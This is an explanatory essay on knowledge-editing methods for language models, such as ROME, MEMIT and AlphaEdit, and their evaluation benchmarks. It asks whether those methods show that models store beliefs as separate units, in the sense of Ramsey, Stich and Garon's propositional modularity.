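# Does Knowledge Editing Show Whether Language Models Store Beliefs as Separate Units?

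## What does it mean for a belief to be a separate unit?

Knowledge editing changes what a trained language model outputs about a chosen fact without retraining the model from scratch. A researcher might take a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in" with "Paris", alter some of its internal numbers until it answers "Rome", and then ask it which country the tower stands in, how to get there from Berlin, and where the Louvre is. Editing is useful because facts go out of date and retraining is expensive. It also bears on an older question in the philosophy of mind. Each belief may be a distinct internal state that could in principle be gained or lost alone, or a mind may store its beliefs together, so that nothing inside it corresponds to one belief rather than another.

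Philosophers disagree about whether language models have beliefs. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) defines a language model, in the strict sense, as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Shanahan accepts talk of the knowledge encoded in a model but thinks it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity". In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses a broader category, "generalized propositional attitudes", which includes even a thermostat's representation of the temperature and so leaves open whether the system has a mind. The question of separateness needs only this weaker notion, because it concerns how a system organizes the information it stores, and we can ask it before deciding what to call that information.

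### Propositional modularity

Editing experiments come closest to testing a version of the question that Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) raised in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They started from folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by what they believe and want. Beliefs and desires are propositional attitudes, or attitudes to a proposition such as *it is hot outside*. They argued that folk psychology makes three claims about these attitudes. First, beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that a person can gain, lose or act on one while the others stay as they are. Second, beliefs have meanings of their own, which psychological generalizations can refer to. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains delays the train, and who learn that there is snow in the mountains, typically come to believe that the train will be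 late. Third, beliefs cause other beliefs and, eventually, behaviour. Ramsey and colleagues called the three claims together propositional modularity.

Ramsey and colleagues illustrate discreteness with a man named Henry, who wakes from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, and nothing else. The story does not strike ordinary listeners as incoherent. Ramsey and colleagues stress that discreteness requires little. It allows beliefs to depend on other beliefs, since Henry could not have had this one without many others about cars, keys and refrigerators. It also allows one new belief to bring others with it. On hearing that the keys are in the refrigerator, Henry may conclude that they are not in the ignition or in his jacket pocket. "But then again he may not." On the folk conception, he could believe for a long time that the keys are in the refrigerator and still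 go on searching the bedroom.

A second example concerns which beliefs a person uses on a given occasion. The butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the morning train is out of service. He concludes that the butler is lying. He may have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and according to folk psychology there is normally a fact of the matter about which. One belief can be active while the other, which would have supported the same conclusion, is not. Functional discreteness therefore means that beliefs can be removed separately and can also be active separately. An editing experiment tests separate removal fairly directly, but researchers can only infer separate activity from what stops working after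 the edit.

Many psychological models of memory store beliefs as separate units. In the semantic networks of the early 1970s, each stored proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node for one proposition leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Answering a question involves spreading activation along the links, and a search can finish without reaching some nodes, such as the one for *cats have paws*. A psychologist who uses the model can list which propositions took part in any episode of remembering.

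### Networks A and B

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted this with a small neural network they built. A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another through connections of varying strength, called weights. Network A had 16 input units, 4 hidden units between input and output, and 1 output unit. Each input was a sentence in binary code, with eight digits for the subject and eight for the predicate, so *dogs have fur* was 11000011 00001111 and *cats have fur* was 11001100 00001111. They trained the network on sixteen propositions, ten true (such as *fish have scales*) and six false (such as *fish have fleas*), using backpropagation, which repeatedly adjusts every weight to reduce the error at the output. They stopped when the network's output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one.

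The trained network holds all sixteen verdicts in 68 weights and five biases (a bias is a constant added to a unit's input). Every question goes through the same four hidden units. No weight stores only *dogs have fur*, because each weight contributes to the answers about many propositions, and each answer depends on weights throughout the network. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition *dogs have fur* helped to produce a given output. According to folk psychology, that kind of question does have an answer in Clouseau's case.

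Sharing weights also helped Network A judge propositions it had not been trained on. Its training set included *dogs have legs* but not *cats have legs*, yet it correctly judged *cats have legs* true and *cats have scales* false. In training, dogs and cats had the same answers for fur, paws and fleas, and the weights that produced those answers also produced the new ones.

The three philosophers then trained Network B on the same propositions plus one more truth, *fish have eggs*. In a semantic network, this seventeenth proposition would be one more node. But they found the differences between A and B to be "many and widespread", and could not pick out any portion of them as the belief about fish eggs. They also argued that one could train any number of networks on slightly different lists, all of which would encode *dogs have fur*, but which would share no common description in terms of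 weights and units. Folk psychology treats the people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural kind, but the corresponding networks do not appear to form one.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because Network B was trained separately, not made by altering Network A. Two networks trained on identical data can have quite different weights if they start from different random values, so widespread differences between A and B do not show that adding one proposition to A would have required widespread changes. A better experiment would start with a single trained network, look for a small change that adds or replaces one proposition, and check whether the network's other propositions stay the same.

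Ramsey and colleagues argued only that if a certain kind of network is the right account of human memory, then eliminativism about beliefs is true, meaning that beliefs do not exist, any more than phlogiston does. The network must spread information widely over its weights, have hidden units that do not stand for anything in particular, and be offered as a theory of psychology rather than of the underlying hardware. They did not argue that human memory is like this, and thought it too early to tell. They pointed out that anyone who finds eliminativism absurd can instead take the argument as a reason to doubt that such networks are the right account of memory.

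The condition about psychology matters when the argument is applied to language models, because engineers build these models to predict text, and few people would offer one as a theory of how Henry remembers things. An editing experiment can therefore show how one large trained network stores information, but it cannot by itself establish whether people have beliefs.

### The possibility of a hidden code

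One objection in the 1990 paper is that Network A may store beliefs discretely in a code nobody has noticed, much as a word processor stores sentences. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so someone looking at the raw contents of the memory would struggle to locate any sentence. Each sentence is still stored discretely, because a person who knew enough about the system could erase it by changing the right addresses and leave the other sentences untouched.

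Ramsey and colleagues conceded that it might. They had no argument that came close to ruling such a code out, and they accepted that if someone found one their own argument "would be seriously undermined". What they denied was that the bare possibility should worry them. The critic had to show that a hidden code was likely. (They rejected separately the suggestions that beliefs are patterns of activation in the network, or dispositions to produce such patterns.)

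The word-processor example also supplies a test. A belief is a separate unit if some intervention can remove or replace that one proposition and leave the rest intact, even if the storage is physically scattered or looks disorderly to a human. Knowledge editing attempts roughly this on networks with billions of weights instead of 73 numbers, and Chalmers describes it as in effect editing a system's beliefs.

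A clean edit would be some evidence for a hidden discrete code, although the editor might have covered up the old fact with a new response instead of removing it. A messy edit is harder to interpret. Someone who overwrote the wrong memory addresses in a word processor would damage several sentences, but this would show only that they did not yet understand the format.

### The parts of a transformer

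Nearly all current language models are transformers, and following the editing experiments requires knowing a few of their parts. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) explains these parts for philosophers. The model splits the text into tokens and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B, a mid-sized open model). Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector it receives, so each token position has a running vector, called the residual stream, that accumulates the contributions of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model turns the running vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

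Each layer has two parts. One of them, attention, moves information between positions. It compares a "query" vector computed at one position with "key" vectors computed at others, and the closer the match, the more it copies of that other position's "value" vector. In "The Eiffel Tower is located in", the model makes its prediction at the word "in", so anything it has stored about the tower must reach that position through attention.

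The other part, the MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron), works on every position separately. It contains thousands of neurons, and each neuron amounts to a pair of vectors: one detects a pattern in the running vector, and the other is what the neuron adds when it finds that pattern. If *x* is the running vector, *k*ᵢ the detecting vector of neuron *i* and *v*ᵢ its output vector, the layer computes

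*x* → *x* + *a*₁*v*₁ + *a*₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*v*ₙ, where *a*ᵢ = *f*(*k*ᵢ · *x*).

The dot product *k*ᵢ · *x* measures how well the running vector matches the pattern, and *f* is a simple non-linear function. Many newer models multiply two such matches to get *a*ᵢ, but the output is still a fixed vector scaled by one number. Researchers therefore often describe an MLP layer as a key-value memory, with *k*ᵢ as the key and *v*ᵢ as the content stored under it. Grindrod reports a common view that attention passes information around while the MLP layers bring in new information. This view holds only as a generalization, since some attention components also store facts.

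The vectors *k*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ consist of weights, which are set in training and stay the same for every prompt. The numbers *a*ᵢ and the running vector *x* are activations, which the model computes afresh for each text. Chalmers relates this to the distinction between lasting beliefs and current judgments. A person believes that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. If a network has lasting beliefs of that kind, they would be in the weights, while a judgment it is making at this moment would be in the activations. Ramsey and colleagues had made the same point about lasting beliefs with a question about kangaroos. The reader has believed for years that they are marsupials, but probably hasn't thought of it today. So an experimenter who wants to change a lasting belief should look mainly to the weights.

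In these experiments, researchers write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). An edit changes only the object, giving (Eiffel Tower, located in, Rome). Triples are easy to take from a database and turn into test questions. But researchers chose to divide knowledge this way, and the network may not store it in the same units.

### Storage and inference

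Two properties can make a belief fail to be a separate unit, and people who discuss "holism" tend to treat them as the same. Storage holism is the view that each part of a network helps to encode many facts and each fact is spread over many parts, as in Network A. Inferential integration is the degree to which a system combines a stored fact with others to draw conclusions, wherever the network stores that fact.

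Researchers are still working out how holistic storage in transformers is. For some years the standard view was that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions in the space of activations, so that a single neuron responds to a mixture of unrelated things. That would fit the 1990 description of hidden units with no comfortable interpretation. Newer work suggests that most neurons are less mixed than this. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons in one open model, Qwen3-32B, have one main function, counting a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, but presents this as a working hypothesis. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a related model and found that most neurons have either a single computational role or one whose effects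 far outweigh those of the others.

If this holds up, one of the three conditions behind Ramsey and colleagues' argument looks doubtful for language models. But it does not yet show that the models have separate beliefs, because a neuron for the Titanic, one of Cammarata's examples, corresponds to a concept, and a belief needs a proposition. Chalmers gives the example of a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, which might be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*.

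The most striking evidence of localized storage has the same limitation. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that respond strongly and steadily to one well-known person or place across many different prompts. They then reversed the sign of such a neuron's activation and amplified it. When they did this to the neuron for Barack Obama, Qwen2.5-7B's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Donald Trump barely changed. Suppression had a similarly entity-specific effect for 131 of the 200 entities they tried. Results in six other models were weaker. Network A lacks this kind of discreteness, but the unit is the entity, not the proposition. The equivalent for Henry would be losing the ability to recall anything about his car keys.

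Individual facts look more spread out. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, although those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact. They also describe a single neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt is about who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Disabling the neuron to change one of these facts could therefore damage the other. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, report that a model can have several working paths to the same fact about the same entity. This redundancy makes a fact hard to remove, but it differs from holism because a fact with several paths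 to it can still be separate from other facts.

Storage holism and inferential integration have different implications for what an edit should change. Suppose a researcher edits a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. If storage is strongly holistic, the changed weights also helped encode other facts, so the model should now get some of those wrong, including facts with no logical connection to the tower. For example, it might name the wrong city for the Louvre. If storage is discrete, a well-aimed edit should not affect what the model says about the Louvre. Integration concerns the answers that *ought* to change. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, a well-integrated model should now answer Italy, while a poorly integrated one will still answer France.

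Discrete storage and integration can each occur without the other. If someone changes "Paris" to "Rome" in one sentence of a word-processor document, no other sentence changes, even if it should, so the document has perfectly discrete storage and no integration. A network edited to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome could get the Louvre's location wrong and still put the Eiffel Tower in France, which would combine holistic storage with poor integration. So if a model keeps answering "France" after the edit, that is not in itself evidence that its facts are stored holistically, and if it switches to "Italy", that is not evidence against discrete storage. Henry's case already allowed for both outcomes. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an early study of how to detect and update beliefs in these models, tested separately whether changing one belief correctly changes the beliefs it entails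 and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

Integration still matters to propositional modularity, which includes the claim that beliefs cause other beliefs. In folk psychology, Henry can have a belief about where the keys are and miss any one consequence of it. But it would be odd to say he has the belief if it never contributed to any conclusion or action, and he could only repeat the sentence when prompted with its first half. Ramsey and colleagues did not say how many consequences a state must have to count as a belief.

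## How do researchers find a stored fact and rewrite it?

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where a language model stores a fact, such as the location of the Space Needle, and change it there. They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters and is very small by current standards. They used causal tracing to look for the activations that carry a fact while the model answers, and ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change the weights that seem to produce those activations. Many later editing methods follow the same plan, known as locate-and-edit.

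### Causal tracing

Causal tracing runs the model on one prompt in three ways. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, and the researcher saves all the activations.

In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for the tokens of "The Space Needle" before they enter the first layer. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so it still indicates that the answer is a city, but the noise removes the information about which building is meant. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.

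The restoration run uses the same noised subject. This time the researcher picks one token position and one layer, and overwrites the corrupted vector there with the vector saved from the clean run. The model then computes the remaining layers as usual. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, the restored vector carried information that the noise had destroyed. The tracing effect of that vector is a difference of probabilities:

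tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noised subject, one state restored) − *p*(Seattle | noised subject).

If restoring a state raised the probability from 0.001 to 0.401, its tracing effect would be 0.400. A state that undid all the damage would have an effect of 0.922. Repeating the measurement for every position and layer gives a grid of effects for the whole prompt.

Meng and colleagues averaged such grids over 1,000 facts. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. Restoring a state in the last layers at the end of the prompt helped a great deal, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from there. Surprisingly, restoring a state in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped, even though the model has not yet reached the words "is in the city of" at that position. Restoring a single state there, at layer 15, recovered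 8.7 of the roughly 18.6 percentage points lost.

They then restored only what the MLP layers or the attention components had added at that position. Restoring one layer's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The MLP contributions recovered up to 6.6 points and the attention contributions 1.6. They therefore proposed that middle MLP layers recall properties of the subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later copies the relevant ones to the end of the prompt. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) classes this as a "modular region" view of storage and contrasts it with the view that knowledge lies in the connections between components.

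The need for ten layers at once already counts against the idea that each fact is stored in one layer. Individual facts also differ from the average. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", not "Electric". For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was mostly "Madame", so the model may have predicted the place from a French title without having stored anything about her.

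The results also depend on how researchers damage the prompt. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower. The peak in the middle MLP layers of GPT-2 XL was two to five times higher with noise than with a swapped name. They suspect that noise puts the model into states that ordinary text never produces, though they do not call the noise results illusory. They also found that restoring several layers together gives a sharper peak than adding up the effects of single layers.

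A trace measures activations, so even a perfect one would show only that the running vector at "Needle" carries information about Seattle by a certain layer. It wouldn't identify which weights put that information there.

### MLP layers as memories

The step from activations to weights relies on treating an MLP layer as a key-value memory. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) developed this view by examining individual neurons. The researchers sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer model and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each one most strongly. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every sampled key. One key responded to text about television shows, and another to phrases that break off inside a range of times, such as "between 3 pm and 7". In the upper layers, the value attached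 to a key tended to favour words that would follow the key's pattern.

Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) checked this view on newer models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*. They found that the models' own key-value pairs were about as easy to interpret as the features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into simpler features.

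But one of these pairs rarely stores a fact by itself. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates hundreds of pairs in a layer, and that in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction differs from that of every pair in it.

ROME therefore applies the idea to whole patterns of activity. The layer's output is *Wk*, where *k* is the list of neuron activations in the layer, (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), and *W* is the matrix whose columns are the neurons' output vectors *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ. Here a key is a pattern across thousands of neurons, and a value is everything the layer adds in response.

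A single matrix *W* can store many such pairs. Let the keys be the columns of a matrix *K* and their values the columns of *V*. The best *W* brings *WK* as close as possible to *V*. Each weight then helps to store many pairs, as in the 1990 Network A. If the keys point in unrelated directions, someone who knows one key can replace its value without changing the others. Such a memory would satisfy storage holism and still let an editor remove one item at a time. If the items turn out to be propositions, it is a concrete candidate for the hidden code that Ramsey, Stich and Garon could not rule out.

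### The ROME edit

Suppose that training has left the layer with the best *W* for the pairs it stores. To add a new pair, with key *k*∗ for the Eiffel Tower and value *v*∗ for its new location, we look for a matrix *Ŵ* that returns *v*∗ exactly and otherwise fits the old pairs as well as it can:

minimize ‖*ŴK* − *V*‖² subject to *Ŵk*∗ = *v*∗.

Write *C* = *KK*ᵀ. This is the second-moment matrix of the keys, which records how strongly they use each neuron and which neurons they use together. Because *W* was already the best fit, it satisfies *WC* = *VK*ᵀ. Imposing the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ (a vector as long as *v*∗) changes this condition to *ŴC* = *VK*ᵀ + Λ*k*∗ᵀ. Subtracting the old condition from the new one gives

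(*Ŵ* − *W*)*C* = Λ*k*∗ᵀ, and so *Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ.

We find Λ by requiring that the edited matrix return *v*∗ when it receives *k*∗:

*Wk*∗ + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗ = *v*∗, and so Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*⁻¹*k*∗)ᵀ*k*∗).

The numerator is the gap between the value we want and the value the layer gives now. The denominator is a single number that sets the scale. The edit is "rank-one" because the whole change to the matrix is one column multiplied by one row.

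The old values *V* do not appear in the solution. Since *W* already fitted them as well as possible, the formula in effect minimizes ‖(*Ŵ* − *W*)*K*‖², the total change in the layer's output across the old keys. An editor therefore needs *C* but not a list of the stored facts. Meng and colleagues estimated *C* from 100,000 key vectors collected by running Wikipedia articles through the model.

A layer with two neurons shows what *C* does. Suppose *k*∗ = (1, 1), and the old keys use the first neuron heavily and the second very little, so that *C* has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If we ignored *C* and split the correction evenly between the two columns of *W*, the output for an old key (1, 0) would move by half the gap. The ROME formula puts 99 per cent of the correction in the second column, so the output for (1, 0) moves by only 1 per cent of the gap. The outputs for old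 keys that overlap more with *k*∗ still move further.

To obtain *k*∗, the researcher runs the model on a few dozen short random passages that each end with the subject's name, records the neuron activations at the last token of the name, and averages them. For GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues did this at layer 18.

The value *v*∗ is harder to find, since nobody knows in advance which vector would represent being in Rome. The researcher holds the weights fixed, treats the layer's output at the last token of the name as a free variable, and adjusts it by gradient descent (many small steps that each reduce an error) until the model gives "Rome" a high probability after the prompt. A second term in the error penalizes changes to what the model predicts after "Eiffel Tower is a", so that the model still identifies the Eiffel Tower as a tower. The formula then changes the weights. The whole edit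 takes about two seconds.

This search accepts any vector that makes the model output "Rome", whether the vector replaces the old location or leaves it in place and overrides it.

The key does not contain the relation either. A model like GPT-2 reads from left to right, so its activations at "Tower" are the same whether the sentence continues with the tower's location, height or designer. One key therefore serves all of these facts, and *v*∗ replaces everything the layer adds about the tower at that token. A good *v*∗ would change only the part that later layers use for location, but the procedure does not guarantee this. When Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to name Microsoft as the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, the model wrote that Microsoft used the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. They call this "essence drift", and saw less of it in the larger GPT-J. So ROME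 edits at the level of an entity and relies on the search for *v*∗ to limit the effect to one proposition.

### Editing thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits severely damage the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) used ROME to make 10,000 edits in a row to GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. Afterwards the model gave the new answer to only 21.0 per cent of the edited questions, and its accuracy on unrelated questions had fallen from 27.0 to 0.9 per cent.

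Their replacement, MEMIT, drops the demand that the layer return each new value exactly. It looks for the best compromise between all the old pairs and all the new ones. If the columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, those of *R* are the gaps between the new values and the layer's present outputs, and *C*₀ is the weighted second-moment matrix of the old keys, the change to *W* is

Δ = *RK*₁ᵀ(*C*₀ + *K*₁*K*₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

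MEMIT also divides the work among several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It first computes what the running vector at the end of the subject's name should be after layer 8. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the required change, recomputes the activations, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 supplies the rest. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6 per cent. The even division was chosen to keep each change small, so it does not show that the model spreads its own facts over layers in the same way.

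AlphaEdit protects the old keys more strictly. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, start from the null space of the stored keys, which consists of the directions that none of those keys uses. They multiply the proposed change by a projection matrix *P* that keeps only these directions. If *K*₀ holds the old keys, then Δ*PK*₀ = 0, and so

(*W* + Δ*P*)*K*₀ = *WK*₀.

In theory, the edited layer gives every protected key exactly the output it gave before, but in practice the protection is approximate. Hardly any direction is completely unused, so Fang and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue in *K*₀*K*₀ᵀ (a measure of how much the keys use it) is no more than 0.01. They also estimate *K*₀ from 100,000 fact triples, so protection isn't guaranteed for keys outside that sample.

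In their tests, 2,000 edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 made the new answer more probable than the old one on 98.9 per cent of the edited prompts, compared with 65.7 per cent with MEMIT. But the edits also affected prompts about similar subjects, which should have stayed the same. The share of these on which the correct answer was more probable fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent.

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these scores for 2,000 edits. By 5,000 edits, however, all four models they tested preferred the new answer on only 48 or 49 per cent of the edited prompts, which is about chance. GPT-J was back at 97.8 per cent after 10,000 edits, which they could not explain. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2, whose layers have a somewhat different design, the method scored below 50 per cent after 2,000 edits.

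### How researchers score an edit

Most studies of editing test whether the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit, whether it does so when the prompt is reworded, and whether its answers about similar subjects stay the same. Meng and colleagues built a dataset for these tests, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. In one record, the edit moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. One reworded prompt is "Gazi University is headquartered in". A neighbouring subject is one that shares the old answer, such as the Turkish Historical Society, which should remain in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbours because their keys are likely to resemble the edited key, so the edit is more likely to change facts about them than facts picked at random.

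For the edited prompt and its paraphrases, the score is the percentage of cases in which the new answer is more probable than the old one. For neighbours, it is the percentage in which the old answer is still more probable. ROME's original results on GPT-2 XL, over 7,500 records with one edit at a time, looked like this:

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
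| Finetuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Finetuning with a limit on each weight's change | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

Finetuning here means training the layer further on the new statement. Without a limit on weight changes, it also pushed the new answer onto most neighbours, and with a limit it often failed on a reworded prompt. ROME avoided both problems and lowered the neighbour score by less than three points. On GPT-J it scored 99.9 on the edited prompt, 99.1 on reworded prompts and 78.9 on neighbours. In 2022 this looked much like the clean removal that functional discreteness requires. Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at every layer and found that edits generalized best in the middle layers. They took this as support for their account of where facts are stored, but Hase and colleagues later found that tracing a particular fact does not predict which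 layer is best for editing it.

Hase and colleagues use finer versions of the scores. Their rewrite score is the gain in the new answer's probability as a share of the largest possible gain:

rewrite score = (*p* after the edit − *p* before) / (1 − *p* before).

An edit that raised the probability of "Rome" from 0.02 to 0.95 would score 0.93/0.98, or about 0.95. The paraphrase score applies the same formula to reworded prompts. The neighbourhood score is 1 when the new answer's probability does not change, and falls to 0 for the largest possible change in either direction.

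### What the scores leave out

An edit counts as a success even if the new answer is only slightly more probable than the old one, so similar success scores can hide a large difference in probability. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the scores were 100.0 on the edited prompt and 96.4 on paraphrases, but the new answer's average lead over the old one was 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt and only 62.7 on paraphrases.

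Many later studies also tested edits under conditions that no user would meet. They gave the model the correct earlier words of an answer while scoring each later word (teacher forcing), and cut the output off at the length of the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, instead let the models write freely and had another language model judge the result. Six methods that had scored about 96 per cent now averaged 38.5 per cent on questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had previously got wrong. ROME did better than most, at 58.5 per cent. Some models gave the new answer and then continued with false or irrelevant text. Suresh and Hariharan also found that models with excellent AlphaEdit scores wrote incoherently, though they could not establish whether the editing or a fault in the published code was responsible.

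The paraphrases in CounterFact reword the relation but keep the subject's name. This favours ROME, which finds its key by running the model on that name. Early users noticed that the edit depends on the name. After they changed GPT-2's answer about where cheese comes from, its answer for "fromage" stayed the same. Edits to one named cheese also sometimes affected others.

Editing a fact in one direction may not change it in the other. Meng and colleagues pointed out that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. After an edit placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, GPT-2 still completed "The famous tower in Paris is called the" with "Eiffel Tower". *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) tested this systematically and found that most existing methods do badly when the question gives the new object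 and asks for the subject.

This happens partly because ROME changes the layer's response to the Eiffel Tower's key, and a prompt that starts from Paris or Rome produces a different key. But ordinary training has a similar limit. *The Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" fail to answer the reverse question, and cited one-way edits as further evidence that storage may depend on direction. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that do produce correct answers both ways, and found signs that even these models store the two directions separately. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examines models that fill in missing words anywhere in a text. In these models too, an edit fitted to one key can leave the reverse question unaffected, and the paper proposes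 installing keys from both sides of the statement.

Folk psychology would normally count the two directions as one belief. If a model stores them separately, its entries are discrete but smaller than propositions, and removing one entry does not by itself remove a belief.

The standard scores are also weak evidence of whether a new fact combines with old ones. Meng and colleagues had the edited models write short texts and measured how many words these shared with articles about things that really have the new property. After they edited GPT-2 XL to place Liberty Island in Scotland, it wrote that the island's surroundings "include the stunning Loch Lomond". The model may have combined the island's new location with what it had stored about Scottish lakes, or it may just have produced words that often occur near "Scotland". Counting shared words cannot show which happened.

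## When one fact is rewritten, do its consequences change too?

Researchers can test whether a model's other answers change to match an edited fact by asking it questions whose right answers depend on that fact. In study after study since 2021, edited models have got a large share of these questions wrong, although flaws in the test data and scoring make it hard to measure how large the problem is.

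### Entailed statements

In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, an early study of this question, Hase and another group of colleagues trained models of roughly 100 million parameters to judge statements true or false. They tested the models on pairs in which one statement follows from the other, such as "a viper is a vertebrate" and "a viper has a brain". The models were inconsistent even before any editing. When a model rightly accepted the premise, it was right about the consequence 85.6 per cent of the time. But a model that denies that vipers have brains should also deny that they are vertebrates, and when the models denied a consequence, they denied the premise only 16.5 per cent of the time.

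The researchers then changed the weights to correct premises that a model had wrongly judged false. They compared ordinary training on the one statement with learned optimizers, which are separate networks trained to work out the weight change. After one correction, the models nearly always accepted the premise and judged the consequence correctly in 72 to 76 per cent of cases, depending on the method. Random guessing would score 50 per cent. With the best method, the correction raised accuracy on the consequences by about 17 points, from 58.3 per cent. After ten corrections in a row, the models were right about only 49 to 61 per cent of the consequences.

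In a further experiment, they flipped a model's verdict on each of 8,642 statements in turn and recorded which other verdicts changed. They counted 9.71 million changes, an average of more than 1,100 per flip, and could see no reason why one verdict depended on another. When flipping A changed B and flipping B changed C, flipping A changed C only about 24 per cent of the time. So part of the 17-point gain may have come from this general disturbance rather than from inference. These were small models trained for one narrow task, and later locate-and-edit methods are far more precise. But the experiment shows why a test of consequences also has to include facts that should stay the same.

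### Six tests of a ripple effect

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, built a benchmark called RippleEdits that includes both kinds of fact. They define the ripple effect of an edit as all the other facts that a model must add, change or delete to match the world the edit describes. Some edits have large ripple effects. Moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language spoken in Rome and much else. Giving the musician Prince an extra brother would change far less. Cohen and colleagues use Prince to illustrate their six tests, with an edit that adds Nicholas Carminowe to his siblings:

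| Test | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Who is Nicholas Carminowe's sibling? | Prince becomes an answer |
| Compositionality I | What are the professions of Prince's siblings? | Carminowe's profession becomes an answer |
| Compositionality II | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Carminowe becomes an answer, since Prince founded it |
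| Subject aliasing | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Carminowe becomes an answer |
| Preservation | Which other siblings does Prince have? | Tyka Nelson remains an answer |
| Relation specificity | Who is Prince's mother? | The answer stays the same |

Even this small example leaves some doubt about which facts should change. Elsewhere in the paper, Cohen and colleagues give a rule that derives a person's mother from a sibling's mother. Under that rule, adding a brother for Prince could also change who his mother is.

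They took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples, and wrote the rules and question templates by hand for 54 relations. The edits come in three groups. The 2,000 recent edits are real facts that people added to Wikidata after July 2022, so that older models would not know them. Another 1,000 edits are about random subjects, and 1,000 are about popular subjects from the most viewed Wikipedia pages. In these two groups, the new facts are false but of the right type, such as London as the capital of France. Each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions.

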